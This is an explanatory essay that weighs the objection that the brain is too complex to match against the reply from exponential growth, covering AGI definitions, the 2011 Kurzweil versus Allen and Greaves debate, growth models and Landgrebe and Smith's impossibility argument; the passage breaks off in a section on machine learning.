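# Can human-level machine intelligence be built? The objection that the brain is too complex and the reply from exponential growth

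## What is in dispute: the terms and the possible routes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. A common objection to the possibility of building one is that the human brain is too complex for people to understand, copy or match with a machine, either within this century or ever. The usual reply is that computing power and knowledge grow exponentially, and that exponential growth eventually overcomes any finite complexity.

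Both arguments are hard to assess because their main terms are ambiguous. A person who calls AGI impossible may mean that no machine could ever think, or only that chatbots won't reach human-level intelligence. A person who talks about matching the brain may mean copying its wiring, or doing what it does in a quite different way.

### What counts as human-level

The term AGI has involved a comparison with the brain since Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 paper, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that can reason with general knowledge wherever a job would otherwise need a human. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, recounts this history but proposes a measure that leaves out the brain's complexity. The measure would compare a system with a representative sample of adults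 who finished secondary school on each of ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Only what the system accomplishes would count, whatever its mechanism. On such a measure, the brain's complexity matters only if a machine needs comparable complexity to perform as well.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach and adds a numerical score. It defines an AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten abilities worth 10% each, measured with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

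Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out bodily skills because they wanted to measure the mind, not its sensors and limbs. They dropped six of the 16 broad domains in the model of human ability they started from, including smell, touch and bodily movement, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Others have thought that the body belongs in the test. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* gives two examples. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. The "coffee test", often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee. A system could in principle score 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues and still fail the coffee test.

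A third kind of definition is based on the labour market. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines an AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is much harder than matching an educated adult, though it still requires no physical tasks, such as making coffee.

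Forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI could, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply. The median dates were 2047 and 2116, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study that language models mostly drafted and the human authors checked. One would expect the dates to be close together, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the wording AI Impacts gives covers only what machines could do, not whether firms use them. The phrasing probably accounts for a good part of the 69-year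 gap.

The same system can also count as AGI under one definition and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that existing systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition it considers, the claim holds up only under one based on task performance, and it fails under those based on psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so the individual results are open to challenge, but the coffee example shows that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. The standard also changes over time. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, has said that seven years earlier he would probably have called the present models AGI, though he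 thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience.

### Are humans general?

Some researchers reject the word "general". In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS" because people use the phrase to mean human intelligence, which is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he was talking about what a brain could learn given enough time, memory and data. In that sense, he said, brains approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. LeCun had cited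 chess as an example, since humans play it far worse than computers do. Hassabis found it more remarkable that humans had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun returned to the question in 2026 with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They answer that people never have unlimited time or memory, and that within their actual limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

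The Turing-machine comparison does seem to prove little. With unlimited memory, a home computer from 1980 could also carry out any computation, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. The relevant measure is how well a system learns with the resources it actually has. But Goldfeder and colleagues' conclusion weakens the idea of AGI less than it first appears to. If human abilities are a specialised set, a machine needs only those abilities to match humans. "General" is then a bad name for the goal, but the goal itself is unchanged and, if anything, looks slightly easier to reach.

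### Performance and understanding

People who ask whether a machine could be *genuinely* intelligent are often asking about something that none of these tests measure. The philosopher John Searle distinguished two claims in 1980. Weak AI is the claim that computers can be useful tools for studying the mind and can behave as if they understood things. Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program really does understand and has a mind. Goldfeder and colleagues describe the resulting worry that a machine might pass every benchmark for AGI and still only simulate intelligence, because it has no subjective experience. They set the matter aside because it gives engineers nothing they could test.

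Many writers use "strong AI" as another name for AGI, while others reserve it for conscious machines, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. Whether a machine can match human performance is a separate question from whether it is conscious. Someone can deny that a machine will ever understand anything and still expect machines to do every intellectual job that people do. Even if a machine did all those jobs, Searle's question of whether it understands anything would remain open, however fast its processors ran. The objection from the brain's complexity is mostly about performance, and it makes sense to judge it on that basis.

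### Four ways to say "never"

"Machines won't match the human mind" can mean at least four different claims, and people who make one of them often get a reply to another.

Somebody may mean that a machine mind is impossible in principle, so that no amount of money, time or cleverness would produce one. The size of the brain can't establish this, because a brain, however large, is a finite physical object that grows from a single cell. Anyone who defends the claim has to name something that brains do and that no machine of any size could do.

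A weaker claim is that AGI is unattainable in practice. A complete table of the best move in every legal chess position exists as a mathematical object, but there are so many positions that nobody could ever compute or store it. AGI might likewise be possible in principle but out of reach for any real civilisation. Complexity matters a great deal to this claim, which depends on how much work building AGI would take and how much work people can ever do.

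Others say only that AGI is far off. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves took this view in a well-known 2011 essay on the brain's complexity. They were writing about the "singularity", the point at which increasingly intelligent machines surpass all human capabilities. In the extracts collected in *Existential risk from AI*, they suppose that it "might one day occur" but expect it to be "a very long time coming". A proof that machine minds are possible would not count against their position.

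Finally, someone may think AGI is unattainable by present methods. LeCun says of the hope that language models will reach AGI, "It's just not going to happen." Hassabis shares some of this doubt but is still optimistic. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's. If today's models stop improving before they reach AGI, that would confirm his view of the methods but would not by itself show that AGI is far off.

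The argument from exponential growth is a reply to people who think AGI is far off and, up to a point, to people who think it is unattainable in practice. It is not a reply to people who think AGI is impossible in principle, because their objection applies to computers of any speed.

### Three routes to the software

AGI needs the right program as well as fast hardware. *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, AI Impacts' outline of the reasoning in Allen's essay, lists three ways to get that program: scientists could learn how the brain works and apply its principles, they could duplicate a brain, or engineers could create something equivalent from scratch. Allen concluded that human-level AI will not arrive by 2045, which is true only if all three routes fail by then.

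The objection that the brain is too complex applies most directly to the attempt to understand the brain and build a machine on the same principles, because that attempt fails if nobody can work out how the brain produces thought.

It is less clear whether Allen's objection applies to copying a brain. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that scanning allows people to model systems they do not understand, much as a photocopier reproduces a page in a language its owner can't read. Allen's argument already contains an answer. A scan shows the parts, but a model that runs also requires knowledge of how each part behaves. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, support him for now. They describe inferring a circuit's function from its structure as an unsolved problem, and note that nobody yet knows which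 biological details a faithful copy must include. So the copyist must understand the parts, though perhaps not the whole. That demands less than explaining thought, but the brain's complexity remains an obstacle because there are an enormous number of parts to scan and measure.

A copy in the strict sense is an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues follow definitions that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008. A *simulation* gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever means. An *emulation* does so by reproducing the original's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would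 find the memory, or report that there was none. It is hard to decide what level of detail an emulation should reproduce, which might be whole neurons or the molecules inside them. AGI does not require emulation, because a machine could satisfy any of the definitions of AGI above without being a copy of anybody.

The remaining route is to build something equivalent by other means, and the brain's complexity is no direct obstacle to that. Chess programs beat Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, and their programmers never had to find out how his brain picks a move. Allen extends his objection to this route on the ground that AI research also gets harder as it advances. This may be so, but the evidence would have to come from AI research rather than from counting synapses. The brain's complexity would matter here if anything with human abilities had to be about as complex as a brain.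 That needs a further argument, because some of the brain's complexity is there to keep cells alive and to build a brain out of an embryo, and a machine doesn't need to do either.

### Neurons, synapses and operations

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, combines them and, if the result is strong enough, sends out a brief electrical pulse, or spike. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron influences another. Its strength can change with experience, which is a large part of how brains learn. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or between one thousand and twelve thousand synapses per neuron. Direct counts in other animals give similar figures. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers had densely mapped by 2025 was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It holds about 120,000 neurons and 523 million detected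 synapses according to Zanichelli and colleagues, or about 4,400 synapses per neuron.

These numbers measure size, which is not quite the same as complexity. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10^25 molecules, far more than the brain has synapses, yet engineers can predict its flow through a pipe without tracking individual molecules. Much of the dispute is about whether the brain's details average out in this way or matter individually.

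For computers the basic unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. An AI model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it.

To estimate a brain's speed in FLOP/s, a researcher has to choose a mathematical model of the neuron and count the operations needed to run it, because neurons don't do arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues use models that treat a neuron as either a single point or five connected compartments, and estimate 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s for each mouse neuron, a more than tenfold range. Both models leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

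### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by a constant factor in each unit of time. If it starts at x₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

and T is the doubling time. Logistic growth begins in almost the same way but levels off at a ceiling K:

x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/T))

The two formulas give nearly equal values while x is small compared with K. Suppose something starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, and the logistic version has a ceiling of 1,000.

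| Year | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

Up to year 4 the curves differ by less than 2%, and few records of technological progress are precise enough to show so small a difference. Someone with only those early readings could not tell which curve they came from, although by year 15 one value is more than thirty times the other. A higher ceiling only postpones the problem. With a ceiling of a million, the curves stay within about 3% of each other until year 15 and then diverge in the same way, because ten doublings produce a thousandfold increase.

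The reply from exponential growth can still succeed if growth slows. Suppose AGI requires some fixed level N of the growing quantity. Exponential growth reaches N after T · log₂(N/x₀) years, where x₀ is the current level and T is the doubling time in years. Underestimating the brain's demands by a factor of a thousand therefore delays the date by only about ten doublings, or twenty years at a doubling time of two years. This is why people who trust in exponential growth are so relaxed about large numbers. Logistic growth, which levels off at a ceiling, also reaches N, somewhat later, if N is below the ceiling, but otherwise never does. The reply therefore depends on where the ceiling lies relative to N, and early growth data provide almost no evidence about that.

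Both calculations also assume that the growing quantity is the one AGI needs, and that N is fixed. Operations per second may double on schedule while knowledge of the brain does not. And if each advance in understanding makes the next one harder, as Allen and Greaves believe, then N increases as researchers make progress, and the outcome depends on whether understanding grows faster than N.

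## The two arguments as their authors state them

The best-known exchange was in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that the singularity would come in about 2045. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) answered that it would take far longer, because people would first have to understand the brain. A week later, in *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) defended his view and complained that Allen did not appear to have read the book. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a sceptical blog post from that month, reprints long passages from both essays.

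Neither side thought AGI was impossible in principle. Allen and Greaves granted that the brain is a finite set of neurons that obeys physical laws. The two sides disagreed about how fast people could understand the brain and how much of it they would have to understand.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil holds that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. Engineers design new chips with software that runs on existing chips, for example, so better chips speed up the design of their successors. If x measures how good the technology is, and its rate of improvement is proportional to x, then

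dx/dt = kx

and x grows exponentially with a doubling time of (ln 2)/k, or about 0.69/k. The exponential shape depends on the feedback. If better tools stop speeding up the next improvement in proportion, growth is no longer exponential.

Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the 2001 essay that Allen and Greaves cite, blames most bad forecasts on an "intuitive linear" view, in which people assume that today's rate of progress will continue. An exponential curve is so flat in its early stages that people who lived a thousand years ago saw no trend. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his claim that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. The arithmetic works if the rate doubles every decade and each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. With a smoothly rising rate, the total is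 about 14,800. Both figures treat progress as a single quantity that can be added up, which is doubtful because scientific understanding, unlike the number of transistors on a chip, has no agreed unit.

Any particular technology eventually runs into limits, but Kurzweil argues in an essay for the online magazine Edge that approaching those limits pushes researchers to find a replacement. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, transistors replaced them. He counts five such technologies in 20th-century computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and expected three-dimensional computing to be the sixth. Growth in each technology could follow a logistic curve while growth across the series stayed close to exponential.

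The series can't continue forever either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who is much less optimistic than Kurzweil, acknowledges in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil expects every exponential to level off. Kurzweil thinks present trends will continue until they reach fundamental physical limits. In the formulas above, this means he thinks the ceiling K is very high.

Kurzweil's date for the singularity depends mainly on hardware. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he extrapolated how much computation a given sum of money would buy and combined this with a guess about how much computation it would take to transform society.

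### Allen and Greaves's argument

Allen and Greaves thought that this kind of extrapolation left out the hardest part of the problem. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs advanced software as well as fast hardware.
2. People can't write that software until they have a detailed scientific understanding of human cognition.
3. They are only beginning to understand cognition, so they could finish by 2045 only if progress sped up enormously.
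4. Progress will not speed up that much, because scientific discovery is irregular and the brain gets harder to understand as people learn more about it.
5. So human-level AI will not arrive by 2045.

They went further in their closing lines, predicting that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

Nobody in the exchange disputes that AGI needs software. A faster processor makes a chess program from 2011 play better chess, but it doesn't enable the program to hold a conversation. The claim that people must understand cognition before they can write the software is much more contentious, and most of the argument depends on it.

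Allen and Greaves support that claim with the example of a bird, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also discusses. A programmer who wanted to simulate how a bird flies in different conditions would need more than a complete diagram of its anatomy, because the diagram shows where the muscles and feathers are but not how they work together in flight. They argue that a wiring diagram of the brain would be insufficient for the same reason. They add that researchers who tried to build simulations by connecting model neurons kept finding that they needed to know what the neurons were for.

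The example is a good argument against the view that a map of the brain would be enough to simulate one. It gives less support to Allen and Greaves's stronger claim that Kurzweil's timetable requires much faster progress in understanding "every facet of the human brain". A programmer simulating a bird's flight has to know how the parts of the wing work together, but can ignore how the bird digests seeds. Some facets of the brain probably matter as little to intelligence as digestion does to flight, although it is hard to say in advance which ones.

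Allen and Greaves considered the possibility that engineers would build AI from scratch, without a theory of the brain. They were pessimistic because the AI programs of the time were brittle. A medical program might contain vast detail about the human body and still be unable to infer that a tightrope walker has a good sense of balance. A reader replied in the forum thread *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* that by the time AI could make that inference, human-level AI would probably not be far off.

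Language models now make such inferences easily, and their developers did not need a theory of human cognition to build them. This seems substantial evidence against the second premise as Allen and Greaves stated it. They could still defend the weaker claim that engineers can reproduce many human abilities, but not all, without understanding cognition.

### The complexity brake

They expect slow progress partly because important discoveries come at irregular intervals, and a new one may force scientists to revise what they thought they had settled. AI Impacts cites examples from the essay, including long-term potentiation, the lasting increase in a synapse's strength after repeated use, and neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself. But a field that advances in unpredictable jumps can still advance quickly on average.

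The complexity brake does more to support Allen and Greaves's conclusion. They say that as researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending their theories in more complicated ways. In the brain, closer study reveals more variation among neurons, so each discovery adds to what a complete theory would have to explain.

The brake can be written into Kurzweil's equation. Let d(x) be the difficulty of the next step once knowledge has reached x:

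dx/dt = kx/d(x)

If d stays constant, knowledge grows exponentially as before. If d rises in proportion to x, then researchers with tools twice as good face problems twice as hard, and knowledge grows linearly. If d rises faster than that, progress slows.

Both sides could accept this equation, since they differ only over how d behaves. Allen and Greaves describe the brake in words but never estimate d, so they give no figure for how quickly the difficulty rises. AI Impacts makes a related criticism, that it is hard to conclude from "progress is slow and there is far to go" that people won't arrive by a particular date. This criticism applies especially to the forecast for the end of the century, because a moderate brake might easily rule out 2045 and still leave plenty of time before 2100.

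### Whether the total is more predictable than its parts

Allen and Greaves wrote that Kurzweil's law is not a physical law, and that such extrapolations "will work until they don't". Kurzweil replied that many scientific laws describe the combined effect of a huge number of unpredictable events. For example, physicists can predict the pressure of a gas very precisely even though nobody can predict where a particular molecule will go. He argued that the overall price and performance of computers likewise follow a regular path, even though nobody can predict whether a particular research project will succeed.

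The comparison is statistically sound up to a point. If a total is the sum of N independent contributions of similar size, its random variation relative to its size shrinks roughly as 1/√N. A litre of air contains about 2.7 × 10^22 molecules, so the relative variation is of the order of one part in a hundred billion. For 10,000 independent research projects it would be about 1%, which is still small enough for a useful forecast. This answers the point about irregular discovery well, because the surprises in individual projects could mostly cancel out.

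Averaging across projects doesn't answer the complexity brake, because it cancels out differences between projects but not a change that affects them all. If every project in neuroscience becomes harder as the field matures, the average project does too, and overall progress slows quite predictably. Research projects are also less independent than molecules, because they depend on the same funders and fashions.

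Kurzweil also replied that Allen had confused a single technology with the larger trend. Vacuum tubes eventually stopped shrinking, but computers kept improving because researchers moved on to transistors. This reply has some merit, though five technologies provide only four transitions, a small number from which to infer a law. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* parodies the reasoning as the belief that people will solve every future problem because they solved the past ones, and admits that the parody may be unfair. Kurzweil can point to a mechanism, since the prospect of profit directs effort towards a replacement, but that effort can succeed only if a replacement is physically possible.

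The online *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* includes the complaint that Kurzweil picked his examples and ignored the many technologies that violate his law, although one reader objected that the complaint names none of them. Passenger aircraft are a fair candidate, since they fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s. Kurzweil could reply that aircraft are not an information technology. That would save the law, but the law would then cover neuroscience only if neuroscience is an information technology. Brain scanning produces data and benefits directly from faster computers. The two sides are more or less arguing about whether understanding those data also counts as an information technology.

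### Principles instead of parts

Kurzweil also denied that anyone has to understand every part of the brain. In his reply, he said he had never proposed simulating a whole brain from the bottom up without knowing what its parts do. He argued that researchers should find out how each type of neuron works and how the larger modules connect, then use the methods they discover to guide the design of AI.

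He has illustrated this with the pancreas. A single islet cell, the kind that makes insulin, has extremely complicated chemistry, and a full model of it would be very large. A model of how the whole pancreas releases insulin and digestive enzymes is simpler. A device that measures blood sugar and delivers the right dose of insulin can do part of the organ's work without reproducing any of the cell's chemistry. If the brain is similar, the principles by which it works may be much simpler than its parts.

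In describing the complexity brake, Allen and Greaves say they expect theories to grow more complicated as knowledge deepens. This directly contradicts Kurzweil's claim in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that a new theory can reduce complexity by tying together ideas that had seemed unrelated. The history of science contains examples of both. Newton replaced separate accounts of falling bodies and planetary orbits with a single theory of gravity, whereas molecular biologists have mostly added more genes, proteins and exceptions to their picture of the cell.

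The pancreas is a favourable example for Kurzweil because doctors already know which of its outputs matter. They can test an artificial one by checking the patient's blood sugar. A brain's outputs include everything a person can say, learn and plan, and nobody has a short list of the quantities a simplified model would have to get right. Researchers can leave out detail once they know what it contributes, but finding that out may be a large part of the work that Allen and Greaves had in mind.

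### Repetition in the brain, and the dispute with Myers

Allen and Greaves said that a computer contains billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution and experience have individually refined each structure and circuit in the brain. Kurzweil called this "simply impossible". He argued that the genome is far too small to hold a separate design for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so the brain must be built from a limited number of patterns, repeated many times. He estimated that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, contains about a billion pattern-recognising mechanisms.

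Kurzweil had already argued over this point with the biologist and blogger PZ Myers in August 2010, after press reports of a Kurzweil talk suggested that he planned to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. Myers replied, in a post that Gizmodo republished as *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, that the genome contains molecular tools and the regulatory logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings, not the brain's design. A brain develops as cells interact, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions. Anyone who started from the genome would have to simulate that entire development.

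Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to do this and had used the genome only to estimate how much design information the brain contains. The neurologist Steven Novella, who reviewed the dispute in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), accepted that the two men agreed on the practical point that people have to examine brains to reverse-engineer one. They still disagreed about whether one can infer anything about the brain's complexity from the size of the genome.

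In his answer, Kurzweil also pointed to repetition in the brain. He said that one small module recurs about ten billion times in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. Myers replied in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (Freethought Blogs, 2010). He agreed that the cortex consists of broad arrays of similar elements, and that a biologist can recognise a pyramidal neuron, one of its main cell types, at a glance. But he said that each of these neurons is also "as unique as a snowflake", and that the differences matter and are not in the genome.

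Both men could be right, because two neurons may follow the same general plan and still differ in thousands of connections as a result of the animal's experience. Kurzweil concedes that learning adds a great deal of information, but says that the same is true of AI systems. Copying a particular person's brain would require recording all the learned differences, and their number is a serious obstacle. A machine that learns could acquire such differences for itself, so its builders need only the general plan or another that works as well. Myers's objection is therefore much stronger against emulation than against AGI. On Freethought Blogs, he objected to readers who thought he had ruled out a computer with all the brain's capabilities.

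### The genome project as a model for brain science

Kurzweil's favourite illustration of exponential progress is the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 and was due to take fifteen years. About halfway through, he says, researchers had sequenced only 1% of the genome, and critics concluded that the project was failing. If 1% takes seven years, then at a constant rate 100% takes 700. Kurzweil replied that 1% is only about seven doublings from 100%:

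1 → 2 → 4 → 8 → 16 → 32 → 64 → 128

The exact number of doublings is log₂(100), or 6.64. If the sequenced share doubled every year, the project would finish in less than seven years, and its leaders announced completion in 2003. Such a project looks hopeless for most of its duration because half the work is done in the final year. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview about his 2005 book, Kurzweil applied the same analogy to knowledge of the brain.

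Novella objected that sequencing was a task of constant difficulty. The millionth stretch of DNA was about as hard to read as the first, so every improvement in the machines sped up the project by the same proportion. In work on the brain, people solve the easier problems first and the remaining ones get harder. Some DNA was harder to sequence, though. The 2003 version left out about 8% of the genome, much of it highly repetitive, and researchers did not fill in those gaps until 2022.

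A simple model shows how much this objection matters. Suppose that the total research effort put into a problem doubles every T years, and that the effort needed to solve a fraction U of it is proportional to U^a. Sequencing corresponds to a = 1. A larger a means that later progress costs more than earlier progress. The time needed to get from 1% to 100% is then

t = a · T · log₂(100) ≈ 6.64 · a · T

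If effort doubles every year, the wait is 6.6 years for a = 1, 13.3 years for a = 2 and 19.9 years for a = 3. Rising difficulty therefore multiplies the delay but does not by itself defeat Kurzweil's argument, because exponential growth in effort is still enough to overcome the difficulty fairly soon.

Suppose the brake is stronger, and each additional percentage point of understanding takes as much effort as all the earlier points together. Each doubling of total effort then adds only one point. If effort grows exponentially, doubling every year, understanding grows only linearly, and the last 99 points take 99 years.

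The doubling time matters as much as the brake. If research effort doubles every ten years instead of every year, the wait from 2011 is 66 years when a = 1, ending in 2077, and 133 years when a = 2, ending in 2144. Even a moderate brake would then vindicate Allen and Greaves's remark about the end of the century. The starting figure of 1% is also only borrowed from the genome project. People could say what share of the genome they had sequenced because they knew how long it was, but nobody knows what share of the brain they understand.

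### Scanners and aeroplanes

Other critics of Allen and Greaves argue that the speed of brain science matters less than either side thinks, because people can build things without understanding them. Cannon appeals to scanning to defend Kurzweil's conclusion, but on grounds that Kurzweil rejects, since Kurzweil wants to scan brains to learn how they work.

The argument from engineering is that people might build intelligent machines without reproducing neurons, just as they built aeroplanes without reproducing feathers or muscles. Dresden Codak's *Artificial Flight and Other Myths* (2010) satirises the opposing view through a learned bird who thinks artificial flight is far off because it assumes that anything that flies must fly the way birds do. The bird admits that humans can glide, but says this is nothing like synthesising the millions of cells in a wing. It adds that, to achieve true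 artificial flight, a machine would have to pass the "Tern Test" by convincing an average bird that it is a bird.

Allen and Greaves's bird and the satirist's bird illustrate different projects, so they don't support opposite conclusions. A programmer has to know how a bird works to simulate a real one, but an engineer can carry passengers through the air without that knowledge.

Engineers still have to understand something about what they are building. The Wright brothers measured the lift of many small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel before they flew in 1903. They had no complete theory of lift and knew little about the physiology of birds, but they found out which wing shapes worked. This suggests that AI researchers need some knowledge of what makes a system intelligent, which they might get from experiments on machines instead of from brains.

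A more serious weakness of the analogy is that aeroplanes match birds only at flying. They are faster and carry more, but they can't land on a twig, repair themselves or find their own food. A machine that matched the human mind only to this extent would be very good at some tasks and useless at others. Building AGI, which must handle the full range of intellectual tasks, is closer to building a machine that does everything a bird does. The aeroplane shows that engineers can outperform nature at one function without copying it, but it doesn't show whether the same method works for every function.

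### What evidence would bear on the premises

The main premises on both sides are empirical, and each would need different evidence. The exception is the premise that AGI needs software, which is nearly true by definition. In its review of Allen's argument, AI Impacts concluded that no one could judge the argument until progress in brain science and in AI was measured in more comparable ways.

| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
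|---|---|
| Computing power will keep growing exponentially | Long records of operations per second per dollar, especially across changes of technology |
| Information technologies in general improve exponentially | Growth rates for a set of technologies chosen before anyone looks at the results |
| The brain gets harder to understand as people learn more | The money and researcher-years behind each comparable discovery, decade by decade |
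| The principles of the brain are simpler than its parts | How well simplified models predict the activity of real circuits and the behaviour of animals |
| The brain repeats a limited number of patterns | How much accuracy a model loses when it treats neurons of the same type as identical |
| Human-level software requires an understanding of cognition | The abilities of AI systems that engineers build without it |

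The last claim in the table affects how much the others matter. If it is false, AGI could arrive soon even if the complexity brake is as strong as Allen and Greaves thought, because AI researchers would not have to wait for neuroscientists. If it is true, records of faster chips are not enough to support Kurzweil's argument. He also has to show that understanding of the brain is growing quickly, and that the brain does not get harder to understand fast enough to cancel the gains.

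## Arguments that no machine could ever do it

Some critics, unlike Kurzweil and Allen, think people will never build a human-level machine, however fast computers become. None has yet proved this, but some of the difficulties they point to are real.

### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a thesis they set out in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which had a second edition in 2025. They claim that AGI is mathematically impossible, not just distant or difficult. They are materialists, so they don't appeal to a soul or to anything else non-physical. Their objection is that nobody can obtain a good enough mathematical model of the processes that produce intelligence. The argument runs roughly as follows:

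1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely a human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which means that a record of their past may be a poor guide to their future.
4. Machine learning comes with a guarantee of good performance only if future data resemble the training data.
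5. So nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence, whether by writing equations or by training a network.
6. So no computer will ever have general intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a special sense. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. A complex system changes its character over time, stays out of equilibrium, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. Having many parts does not make a system complex, so their argument does not depend on the number of neurons in the brain. They count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems, and they say that even the water in a bottle becomes non-ergodic when somebody heats or shakes it.

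That breadth is a reason for caution. Engineers design boilers and water pipes that work, so complexity in this sense can't by itself stop people from modelling a system well enough for some purposes. The two authors accept that partial models exist but deny that one could ever be enough for intelligence.

### One history and the average of many

A process is ergodic, for some quantity X, if the average of X along a single long history equals its average over all possible histories:

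(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞

To show how this can fail, Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5% per round. But a player who stays in the game for long gets about as many losses as wins, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.95, which is a loss of about 5%. For players who start with $100, the two averages separate quickly:

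| Rounds played | Average wealth of all players | Wealth of the median player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $110 | $90 |
| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 50 | $1,147 | $7.18 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

Both columns are correct. A few very lucky players become so rich that they pull up the average, while only about 14% of players have more after 100 rounds than they started with. Someone who watched thousands of people play one round each would recommend the gamble, but anyone who took that advice and kept playing would almost certainly lose nearly everything.

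So data can mislead, but that doesn't mean non-ergodic processes can't be modelled mathematically. A few lines of arithmetic can model this one. Each round adds either 0.405 or −0.511 to the logarithm of wealth. Over a long game, these additions average about −0.053 for practically every player. That is also the average over all players, so the additions are ergodic even though wealth is not.

Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which in their view lack the regularity, or recurrent patterns, that modelling requires. On this account, the obstacle to modelling is the lack of recurrent patterns, which non-ergodicity alone does not establish. The claim that such patterns are missing is much more contentious, because human behaviour is full of them, such as grammar, habits and manners. They also grant that language models produce mostly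 correct syntax.

### Learning from a past that may not repeat

A learning program adjusts itself to reduce its average error on n training examples:

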